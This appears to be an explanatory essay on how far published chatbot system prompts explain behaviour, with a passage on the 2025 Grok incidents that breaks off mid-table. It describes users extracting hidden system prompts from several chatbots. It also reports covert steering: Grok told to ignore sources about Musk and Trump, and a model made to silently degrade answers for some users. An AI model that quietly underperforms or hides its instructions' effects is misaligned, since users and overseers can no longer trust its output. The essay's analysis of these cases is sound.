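# Published system prompts as evidence for why a chatbot behaves as it does

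## How a chatbot's reply is put together, and which companies publish their prompts

A system prompt is standing text that a company places before a user's messages to a chatbot. The model reads it on every turn, but users do not normally see it. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe it as the text that sets a model's guidelines, "personality" and guardrails, and it takes precedence over what the user types. *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), a note from RC Trust, the German research centre where Neumann works, lists safety requirements, legal obligations and product goals among companies' reasons for writing these prompts. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, has got the most popular chatbots to reproduce their prompts. The texts he collected range from 2,300 to 27,000 words each, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*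 (2026), a Greek report that relays the Washington Post's coverage.

Two companies regularly publish their chatbots' system prompts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has done so since August 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of Grok, since May 2025. When one of these chatbots does something strange, people search the published prompt for the line responsible. Whether that is sensible depends on how much of a reply the prompt accounts for, which is easiest to see by following one message through the system.

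### One message, start to finish

When someone asks Claude's website which films come out this weekend, software fills in the blanks, called template variables, in a prompt template that Anthropic keeps on file. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these texts closely, points to a placeholder for the current date and time a few lines from the end of the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. He thinks it comes late because of caching, which lets a company process the unchanging part of the prompt once and reuse the work, as long as whatever varies comes after it.

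Templates can also contain conditions. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the template that xAI published for Grok 3. In that template, the line about searching the web appears unless search is disabled, and the lines about memory appear only if memory is on. Two people using the same product on the same day can therefore get different prompts from the same template.

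Only the company can edit the template, but one employee may be able to do so alone. Willison quotes Igor Babuschkin of xAI blaming an early Grok episode on an employee who pushed a prompt change without asking anyone for confirmation. Such an edit changes a text file and can reach users in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes weeks or longer. This difference is much of the reason system prompts exist. According to in.gr, they let a company adjust behaviour without another slow and expensive round of training.

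Text for whichever features are switched on follows the template. Tool descriptions list the functions the model can call, such as web search, and explain how to call them. If the user has memory enabled, the software adds notes from earlier conversations. Willison encountered this added text when he asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described the tool's rules anyway. When he asked where they came from, it replied that a series of blocks follows the core prompt, covering memory, past chats, web search, citations, file creation and so on, depending on the session.

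A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, and Willison has complained about how badly these tools answer questions about themselves. The general point has better support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, repeats his 2025 finding that Anthropic's published text omits the tool descriptions, and adds that this was still true in 2026. Company engineers write these blocks and can change them as quickly as the template. Users also affect them by turning features on and off and by supplying the past conversations that memory draws on.

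The film question needs information that no prompt contains, so the model produces a request to search, the company's software runs the search, and the results are added to the model's input as text. This is called retrieval, and it can happen several times before the user sees an answer. It is the only step where outsiders write what the model reads. Anyone with a website or a social media account can change this part of the input, about as quickly as a search engine picks up the new page. In July 2025, for example, users asked xAI's Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The name was not in the prompt. To fix the problem, xAI added a line to the prompt saying, in effect, that outside sources about Grok's identity are not to be trusted. Willison published the change on his blog within a week of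 the model's release.

By now the input is one long text made up of the filled-in template, tool descriptions, memories, the user's question and search results. The model turns it into a reply using its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds to any input. If *c* is the whole input and *θ* the weights, the model draws its reply *y* from a probability distribution P(*y* | *c*, *θ*). It does this one short piece of text at a time, adding each piece to the input for the next. Because the model is sampling, the same input can give different replies on different tries. A change in behaviour can come from *c* or from *θ*, and a published prompt is only part of *c*.

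Only the company that hosts a model can change its weights, and only by training, which is slow. But the company can swap one snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) for another about as quickly as it can edit a prompt, and it can route some messages to a different model. So a user may notice a sudden change in the chatbot's manner on a day when nobody edited the prompt.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it can learn about later events only through its input, which includes the system prompt. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August 2026, contains a notice about the export controls that had led to the suspension of an Anthropic model that summer. It also includes an instruction to confirm the facts if asked and not to deny the suspension. Without the notice, a model trained before those events could sincerely tell a user that they had not happened.

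Other texts resemble prompts but affect the model through its weights. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rule-book of about 28,000 words. According to the Future of Life Institute, the people who rate the model's answers during training follow it, and OpenAI teaches some models to reason over it before they answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude serves a similar purpose. A user also extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. Anthropic had used the document in training, and the model could reproduce it from its weights. So when a chatbot recites a set of rules, they may not be in its system prompt.

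Companies also use the two layers to correct problems in each other. In 2026 OpenAI's coding tool Codex carried an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added it after users noticed that ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins, in.gr reports, and the instruction seems to have worked. Someone who read only the prompt would not learn what caused the problem.

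Finally, a classifier, which is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs, may block or alter a reply. The company can adjust its threshold quickly, and retraining it is usually far less work than retraining the main model. Outsiders can't easily tell a classifier's block from a fault. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's most expensive version, found that it would begin to print its system prompt and then stop. Willison first reported a deliberate block. He then added that the interface might be failing to display certain formatting, and later that the text might have come from a search. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell for sure.

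### Why one model behaves differently in different places

A chatbot's configuration is everything besides the model's weights that shapes a reply, including the prompt, tools, retrieval, classifiers, routing and settings. Companies sell the same weights in many configurations. For example, the news listing on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page shows that Grok 4.6 became available in August 2026 on Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms and in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

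In a consumer app, the company supplies the whole configuration. Other firms build the model into their own products through the application programming interface (API), where the developer normally writes the system prompt and chooses the tools. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page states that its published prompts cover the Claude website and phone apps, and that updates to them do not apply to the API. A customer-service bot built on Claude may have a system prompt with nothing in common with the published ones.

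Requests sent through an API can also carry a hidden system prompt. In August 2025 Willison used the API to ask GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, for the current date, with no system prompt of his own, and it answered correctly. The model's weights had been frozen months earlier and could not contain that date, so something had inserted it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, which showed that his prompt had been added to the hidden one rather than replacing it. Another user extracted what purports to be the hidden text, which also set a default level of wordiness. Willison thought the extract was probably accurate but could not confirm it.

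A social media bot is a third arrangement. xAI keeps separate prompts for the Grok chat assistant, for the bot that answers posts on X, and for a feature that explains posts. It has also published short prefixes that it inserts before a developer's text for models served through the API. The bot on X reads public posts, often in the middle of an argument, and replies in public. If someone asks the private app the same question, the same weights receive different text, so there is no reason to expect the same answer. A screenshot of a chatbot's bad behaviour is therefore not much use for finding the cause without the product, the date and preferably the whole thread.

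### Who publishes what

The Future of Life Institute has compared companies' system prompt transparency in three successive editions of its index. To count as fully transparent, a company must publish the exact prompts used in its deployed systems, a version history, and an explanation of the main design decisions.

In the July 2025 edition, which covered seven companies, only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chatbots. Anthropic had shared the prompt for Claude 3 once, in March 2024, before it began regular publication that August. xAI began after two incidents in which, by its own account, an employee had altered Grok's prompt without authorization. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) noted that the prompts appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, within days of the second incident. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu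 AI disclosed no prompts for their hosted services, although the last three had released the weights of their leading models. Outsiders can run those models and test them with any prompt, but they learn nothing by doing so about the prompt in the company's own app. The winter 2025 edition added Alibaba Cloud, which also disclosed nothing, and the findings for the other seven companies did not change.

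The 2026 edition, with evidence up to 3 June of that year, covers nine companies, including Mistral for the first time. Seven of the nine publish no system prompts for their deployed models, and no company from the earlier editions had started to. Anthropic still published dated versions for each model. xAI had not formally stopped, but the Future of Life Institute gives December 2025 as the date of the last update to xAI's repository. The prompts it lists there are for Grok 3 and Grok 4, while the model under assessment was Grok 4.1. This may be why Willison could write in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. xAI's files were still available, but they were old evidence of what Grok was running by the time 4.6 came out.

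Companies' publishing practices are different for coding tools. Mistral released its Vibe coding agent as open source in December 2025, including its prompts, and anyone can read the prompt files for OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. But Anthropic's published prompts do not cover Claude Code or Claude Cowork, as Willison notes with some regret. Whether a company publishes its prompts seems to depend as much on the product as on its general attitude to openness.

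Some companies have also agreed to disclose system prompts to a regulator, which may therefore hold prompts that users cannot read. Under Measure 7.1 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, signatories undertake to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter, which contains the measure. Meta declined to sign.

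### Three views of what a published prompt is worth

The Future of Life Institute holds that publishing system prompts lets outsiders analyse whether a company's safeguards work as intended, and that undisclosed prompts make safety claims hard to check. On this view, a published prompt is real, though perhaps incomplete, evidence about a chatbot's behaviour. For example, a reader can look in Claude's published prompt to find out why it will not quote a song lyric.

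Others treat a published prompt as only the company's claim about what the chatbot was told. The best evidence for this view comes from July 2025. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, but Willison found that the line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. He attributed this to staff updating the repository by hand, which is a charitable reading. Whatever the reason, an outsider reading the published prompts would not have seen the line.

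The remaining view is that people who search the prompt for the cause of a chatbot's behaviour will often not find it there. In a comment on the same episode that Willison reproduced, Ian Bicking called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, since a small edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If a single line could unlock that behaviour in Grok, he argued, the fault lay in how xAI had built the model. Someone can hold this view and still want prompts published. Willison welcomes publication, but he has supplied much of the evidence against taking published prompts at face value.

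The disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is how much of what the model reads is missing from the published text, and whether the missing part matters to the behaviour at issue. The second is whether the product is running the published text now, and whether anyone outside the company could find out. If it is, the third is whether a particular instruction caused the behaviour or the same weights would have produced it anyway. The direct test for the third is ablation, which means removing the instruction, putting the same questions to the model many times, and measuring what changes. An outsider can try this through the API with a published prompt, but only the company can run it on the full configuration that its users met.

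## The case for treating published prompts as evidence

Anthropic's published prompts are the most useful for explaining a chatbot's behaviour, because the company dates them and keeps old versions online. In August 2024 Alex Albert, who led Anthropic's developer relations, announced on X that the company would publish the default prompts for its Claude apps and log changes as it made them, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. The first entries, for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were all dated 12 July 2024, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). That was about six weeks before the announcement, so readers had to trust Anthropic's account of which prompts it used in that period.

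### Two years of dated versions

The Haiku entry was about 115 words long. It gave the model's name, maker and knowledge cutoff, the date, and a few general habits, such as answering simple questions briefly. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to several thousand words and includes a sample conversation about a child's birthday banner. It appears in English, under the date 1 September 2026, on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a page of the company's Korean documentation.

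Anthropic used to keep all the prompts on one page. By September 2026 it had moved to an index with a page per model, and some pages hold several versions. Haiku 4.5's page, for example, has the launch prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision from 18 January 2026. Willison copies these pages into a public repository, where GitHub highlights every word that changed between versions. An automated job checks for changes daily, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna summarises them. He chose Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompts.

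Anthropic also revises the prompts of models that are no longer its newest. One version of its prompt for Opus 5 lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the current models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, so that version probably dates from about then or later. For more than two years, Anthropic seems to have kept its promise to update the page.

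The archive leaves out the API, Claude Code, Cowork and some chats in the apps themselves. Anthropic's index page used to explain only that the apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, so a reader would naturally have taken the published text to be that prompt. Anthropic now says that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions.

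The published Fable 5.1 prompt seems to be written for chats without web search, since it includes an instruction near the end to suggest enabling search when Claude is unsure of something recent. So if Claude searched the web before giving someone a strange answer, it was using a related but different prompt, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how similar the two are.

### Explaining behaviour from the text

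Even so, readers can learn things from the published text that they can't learn from a chat window. In 2024 Claude would not identify people in photographs, and users could not tell whether it was unable to or Anthropic had forbidden it. In the July 2024 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind", which suggests a policy. Willison wondered whether the same models might be better with faces through the API, where that prompt did not apply. This is a good use of a published prompt because an outsider could form a specific guess from it and test that guess.

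An outsider can sometimes check in a minute whether a published prompt explains a chatbot's behavior. The published Claude 4 prompts include the model's exact name in case anyone asks. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison asked Opus 4 what model it was through the API, where those prompts aren't applied. It answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and did not mention Opus 4. This is a single test, but the explanation that the chatbot gets its exact name from the prompt is simple, and there is little reason to doubt it.

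Anthropic has also measured a prompt's effect on more important behaviour. In its evaluation of Opus 5, it reports that the safety instructions in the Claude website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt, in both single requests and longer conversations. If that's right, someone who ignores the prompt will misjudge how the product behaves. But the comparison is between a whole prompt and no prompt, so it doesn't show the effect of any particular line.

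### Reading the changes between versions

Most outside analysis compares one version with the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared its prompt with the February prompt for Opus 4.6. Several additions look like responses to complaints. One bars Claude from trying to prolong a conversation once the user is ready to leave. Another lets it refuse to give a one-word answer on a contested subject, which Willison connects with a popular trick in which people force a yes or no out of a chatbot and post the screenshot. A third prohibits giving diet or exercise numbers to users who show signs of disordered eating, which is a plausible explanation if Claude suddenly refuses to give someone a calorie target.

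Deletions can be informative too. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump is the current president. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because its knowledge ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Opus 4.7's knowledge extends to January 2026, and its prompt no longer includes the statement. This deletion is easier to interpret than most changes because the same prompt gives the new cutoff date, which is the likely reason for it.

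Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 has a basic weakness because the prompt and the weights changed on the same day. If Claude became less clingy in April 2026, the cause may have been the new rule, the new training, or both. Revisions to a single model's prompt are better evidence, provided the company left the weights and the rest of the configuration alone. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 saying that Claude need not apologise to people who insult it. Anyone who had saved earlier replies to insults could have compared them with later ones. Unfortunately, such revisions attract less attention than new models.

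#### The song-lyrics rule

The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in September 2026 is the best test of how much published prompts can explain, because the new prompt contains an obvious possible cause, a long new section on copyright. Under it, Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part. The ban covers a chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that the user pastes in one at a time and claims to have written. After one refusal, Claude must refuse narrower versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, not on what the user says.

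The next paragraph extends the ban to pictures, including any that Claude draws by writing code. Claude may not draw a known character, even in a different pose or colours. In the sample conversation, a parent asks for a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude replied that this was Sonic, so it couldn't use him, and offered a comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl, almost word for word as in the sample. It's hard to see where the axolotl came from if not from this text, although Anthropic could also have used the example in training.

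Days before Anthropic added the section, news broke that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company for training on databases of song lyrics. Willison doubts that the timing is a coincidence, and he may well be right. The rule is oddly thorough about lyrics, even covering the melody, and reads as though a lawyer helped write it.

But the text gives no reason, and there are other signs that Anthropic was thinking about copyright before the suit. PromptHub's *An analysis of the Claude 4 system prompt* describes extracted tool instructions, unpublished by Anthropic, that already forbade Claude to reproduce copyrighted content. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7, published in April 2026, also listed "ip_reminder" among the warnings that the company may add to a conversation. So in September Anthropic may only have put the rule in a new place or made it stricter. A suit over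 lyrics also doesn't explain the ban on drawing Sonic. Willison guesses that Fable had become good enough at drawing with code for the question to arise. The published text would be the same whether the suit prompted the whole section, sped up a section that Anthropic had already planned, or had nothing to do with it.

Some lines do include a reason. The notice about export controls in the Opus 5 prompt includes the explanation that Claude knows of these events only from the notice. The new rule against "genuinely" and "honestly" in Fable 5.1 includes the remark that such words sound disingenuous. These reasons help, but Anthropic wrote them as part of the instructions, to make the model behave better, and may have had other motives that it saw no need to explain to Claude.

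Fable 5's system prompt had a paragraph against fostering reliance on Claude, which among other things told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking. Fable 5.1's prompt drops that paragraph without explanation, though of all the deletions it most deserved one. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) guessed that Anthropic removed it because, at best, it made Claude end conversations too abruptly or, at worst, it reduced usage. The worst case is a little less likely because the new prompt still tells Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation and not try to draw out another turn. Only Anthropic has the data on user behavior under the old rule that would settle the question.

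#### From a refusal back to its cause

When Fable 5.1 politely refuses a user's request for a chorus, the published rule is the obvious explanation but not the only one. According to the same prompt, Anthropic may send Claude reminders when a classifier fires. The prompt lists the reminders' names, including "ip_reminder", but not their wording. So a classifier may have flagged the request and added a text that no outsider has read, or the model may have learned in training to refuse lyrics regardless of its prompt. These refusals look the same to the user. The published rule is some evidence for the first explanation, but it doesn't exclude the others.

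Some interventions may not even produce a refusal that a user could investigate. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Fable 5, the long safety document it releases with a new model, that it had made Claude less effective at helping people build competing frontier models. The measures covered work such as pretraining pipelines and accelerator design, and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. He objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers, and Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers. While the measures were in place, anyone who got a poor answer about chip design because of them would not have found the reason in the prompt archive.

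### Hotfixes, and what their removal suggests

Some outsiders have tried to infer a model's trained behavior from its prompt. The best-known attempt is by Drew Breunig, who writes about building software on language models. In May 2025 he analyzed a prompt that Johnson, the Icelandic collector, had extracted from Claude 3.7. Nearly 80% of its 16,739 words concerned tools. In the rest, Breunig noticed lines that seemed to exist only to stop well-known errors. He thought of these as hotfixes, the programmer's word for quick repairs made until there is time for proper ones.

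One line made Claude number each letter before saying how many letters a word contains, a task that language models were notorious for getting wrong. Another made it quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, because people liked to change one detail and watch the model give the standard answer. A third was an instruction to avoid clichéd imagery in poems. His list also included the statement about Trump's presidency.

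Claude 4 came out that same month. In *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities* (2025), Breunig reported that the new prompt contained none of the 3.7 hotfixes, yet the new model correctly counted the R's in "strawberry" when he asked. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with these behaviours in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. On this view, the company patches an error in the prompt, trains the next model not to make it, then deletes the patch.

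If Claude 3.7 needed a line in its input *c* to count letters, and Claude 4 counts them without that line, then the weights *θ* have changed to make up for its absence, unless some other part of *c* has. Readers could therefore learn a lot about a model's training from its published prompts. They can check how the prompts changed in Anthropic's own archive, which holds dated versions that do not depend on anyone's extraction.

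| Instruction | Published prompts that include it | Published prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number each letter before giving a count | Sonnet 3.5 (November 2024), Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
| Quote a familiar puzzle's conditions first | Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4, Fable 5.1 |
| Avoid hackneyed imagery in poems | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4, Fable 5.1 |
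| Trump is the current president | Sonnet 4, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |
| Avoid "honestly" and similar words | Opus 4.6, Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.7, Fable 5 (June 2026) |

The archive supports Breunig on the counting, puzzle and poetry lines, which disappeared with Sonnet 4 and are still missing from Fable 5.1's prompt more than a year later. It also supports his view that Anthropic wrote the lines because of known errors. In the November 2024 prompt for Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude can count letters accurately only if it numbers them, and that it sometimes gets well-known puzzles wrong because it overlooks small changes to them.

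Other details don't fit his account as well. The published Sonnet 4 prompt includes the statement about Trump, so the statement did not disappear with Claude 4. It is missing from Anthropic's published prompt for Sonnet 3.7, although it was in the text that Johnson extracted. The counting rule lasted through two models, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, so training the next model does not always fix the problem.

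The weakest part of Breunig's argument is the test. He reports asking about only one word, "strawberry", and by 2025 the web was so full of explanations of how many R's it has that a model could have picked up the answer without learning to count. A fairer test would use less famous words and ask each question many times. He reports no test for the puzzles or the poems, and it would be hard to score how hackneyed a poem is.

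Breunig would probably have noticed if Anthropic had moved the counting rule into the unpublished tool text, because he worked from extracted prompts, and the one for Claude 4 ran to about 23,000 tokens with the tool instructions included. So the inference that the weights changed seems sound for letter counting. Anthropic may never have trained for it specifically, though, since a model that reasons better in general would also count better.

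The rule against "honestly" shows why the removal of a rule from a prompt doesn't prove that the model has stopped the behavior. The rule was in Opus 4.6's prompt but not in 4.7's, and in April 2026 Willison presumed that the new model no longer misbehaved in that way. By September a longer version had appeared in Fable 5.1's prompt. Perhaps the habit had never left and Anthropic dropped the rule too early, or perhaps training removed the habit from Opus but not from Fable, which is a different and larger model. An older prompt, for Haiku 3.5, already forbade phrases such as "I need to be honest", so Anthropic has been trying to stop this habit for several generations. Breunig regards the new rule as another hotfix, for a fault that was either hard to train out or reported too late, and suggests watching whether the rule survives into the next generation. That's sensible, but the habit could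 persist even if the rule disappears.

A dated archive also lets readers check other people's interpretations of the prompts. Breunig thought that a rule in Claude 4's prompt against opening with praise was "clearly inspired" by an episode a month earlier, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering. That may be why Anthropic wrote it then. But the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet already forbade openers such as "Certainly!" and "Great!", so Anthropic had the problem long before the GPT-4o episode. He also described malicious code as a new prohibition in Claude 4, but the published prompt for Sonnet 3.7 already banned writing malware, and Claude 4's prompt made the ban longer and stricter. Neither mistake is serious, and anyone with the archive can find them in a few minutes.

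### What a company commits itself to by publishing

Even if nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that any of these prompts was ever in use, publishing them puts the company on record. Each entry is a claim with exact wording and a date, and later evidence can contradict it. For example, xAI's published history lacked the line that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Without that history, there would have been no published record to compare with xAI's explanation. OpenAI publishes no prompt for ChatGPT, so it can't be contradicted in this way.

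A former employee might also contradict the published prompt by describing a different one, or officials at the EU's AI Office might compare the public text with the system prompt that Anthropic has undertaken to report to them. Chatbot behaviour is a less reliable source of contradiction. If Fable 5.1 recited the chorus of a recent hit, the published rule might have been missing from its input, or the model might have disobeyed it, as models sometimes do.

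The commitment can be checked only against copies that other people keep, since a company can edit its own archive. Willison first assembled his history of the prompts in April 2026, so its dates for earlier prompts are the ones Anthropic gave. From now on, an unannounced change to an old entry should show up in his repository within about a day.

The commitment also depends on how much the company claims. When Anthropic's index page mentioned only a system prompt at the start of every conversation, a user who extracted a different text from an ordinary chat could fairly complain. Under the newer wording, Anthropic can reply that the chat had web search on or was not one of the "some chats" that use the published version. The new note is more candid, but it also makes the archive much harder to prove wrong.

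## The case that a published prompt is only the company's word: the Grok incidents

Sceptics about published prompts get most of their evidence from xAI. Three times in 2025, Grok embarrassed the company in public and xAI blamed text in the bot's instructions. From those admissions, outsiders know something about the production prompt (the text the model actually received) and can compare it with what was public at the time.

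### February 2025: an instruction that users found by asking

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February 2025. About a week later, X users asked it who spreads the most misinformation and got it to show its "thought process". Grok replied that it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

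Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed it almost at once. He wrote that an employee had added the line thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) wrongly dates the episode to February 2024. Babuschkin's posts are from 23 February 2025, and Grok 3 did not exist a year earlier.

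Babuschkin also said he was glad that xAI was "keeping the prompts open". At the time, xAI let Grok repeat its prompt to people who asked, but did not publish it. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin explained that xAI left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok.

In this incident, getting the prompt from the running product worked better for users than a public repository would have, because a repository copy might have been out of date. Extracted text usually leaves some doubt about whether the model made it up, but Babuschkin's admission removed that doubt. The text did not show who had written the line or why, and for that users had only xAI's account, which was convenient for Musk. Two days before the line about misinformation, xAI had patched Grok to stop it from saying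 that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. The Verge's report from that July, *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, described both changes as xAI's patches and did not mention a rogue employee.

Grok's return to its old answers didn't last. Around the time of the repair, Grok told Fortune plainly that Musk amplifies disinformation. The Decoder reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder may be right to suspect other controls, such as further training of the model. But Grok also reads posts and web pages before it answers, and those change daily, so the softer answers don't show that xAI did anything. When someone asked xAI to be more open about its other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point", but the repository that xAI opened in May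 contained only prompts.

### May 2025: the edit that led to the repository

On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time according to an xAI statement reproduced in Neowin (2025). That day the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball pitcher's pay and a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok apologised for going off topic and then did it again. In several replies it claimed to have instructions to treat white genocide as real.

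As in February, outsiders could read the prompt only by asking the bot for it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared what Grok gave as its temporary instructions, which reportedly included scepticism of "mainstream narratives". This time xAI was less helpful. In its statement, posted late on 15 May, the company admitted to an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted in Newsday, 2025). It did not name the topic or the person responsible, or quote the instruction, so nobody outside the company can say how close Tufekci's text was to the real one.

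This matters because xAI never explained another reply that Grok gave that week. On 15 May it told a user that it was "skeptical" that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the unauthorized edit, because a model told to doubt mainstream narratives might doubt history too. But the regular prompts that xAI published a day later also told Grok that it is "extremely skeptical", as The Verge noted in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The reply could have come from the unauthorized edit, from a line that xAI had approved, or from the model's training.

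As its main reform, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub with a changelog. TechCrunch reported in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that the company also promised to add checks on employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The first files went up on 16 May and, according to Volcengine's list, covered both the X bot and the chat assistant. Neowin called this the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public, but Anthropic had already been doing so for nine months.

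Publishing the prompt was an odd remedy for this fault. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's account that someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes. A person who did that would be unlikely to post the edit on GitHub. The repository would expose such an edit only if software copied the live prompt into it automatically, but xAI's staff updated it by hand. It also opened too late to document the incident. xAI had restored the earlier prompt by 16 May, so the history on GitHub starts with the repaired text.

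### July 2025: the lines that everyone blamed

In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence had recently been more common than left-wing violence. On Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to the prompts on GitHub. The new lines instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

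The Verge reported the new lines on Monday, before the scandal broke. At that point the repository was working as xAI had promised, since anyone could read a politically loaded change to Grok within a day of its appearance. The Verge also cautioned that xAI might have made other changes it hadn't posted.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok's bot on X began praising Hitler. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in flooding at a Texas summer camp "future fascists", and Grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it chose Hitler, and it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the bot's replies that evening.

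Grok's new instructions were an obvious possible cause. At 10:53 that morning, Fortune had published a report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) on users who blamed them for a rightward tilt in Grok's answers, such as one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Late on Tuesday, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* (Belanger, 2025) quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, an immigration policy expert who noticed the deletion and suggested that the line may have made Grok "become Nazi 4Chan".

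Others reached the same view. On 10 July Czopek quoted Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who compared the instruction to a dial that xAI had turned towards political incorrectness, with predictable results. The same day, Willison's "best guess" was that the posted lines on media bias and political incorrectness were the root of the problem. His guess was reasonable, since xAI had added a line on Sunday and the bot had gone wrong on Tuesday. xAI deleted the line that night, and the deletion looked very much like an admission.

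### xAI's explanation

Late on Friday 11 July xAI apologised and blamed different text. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had put instructions it had retired back into the X bot's input. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

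The times fit what outsiders saw. Sixteen hours from 11 pm Pacific is about 6 pm Eastern on 8 July, and Czopek reports that Grok was calling its earlier posts an "unacceptable error" at around 6 pm. When Fortune published its story about the lines on GitHub, the bot had therefore been running on the old instructions for almost nine hours, and nobody outside xAI knew.

xAI said that it had run ablations and identified three lines as the cause. They don't have much in common with what was on GitHub.

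| Subject | Lines on GitHub from 6 July | Lines that xAI blamed on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
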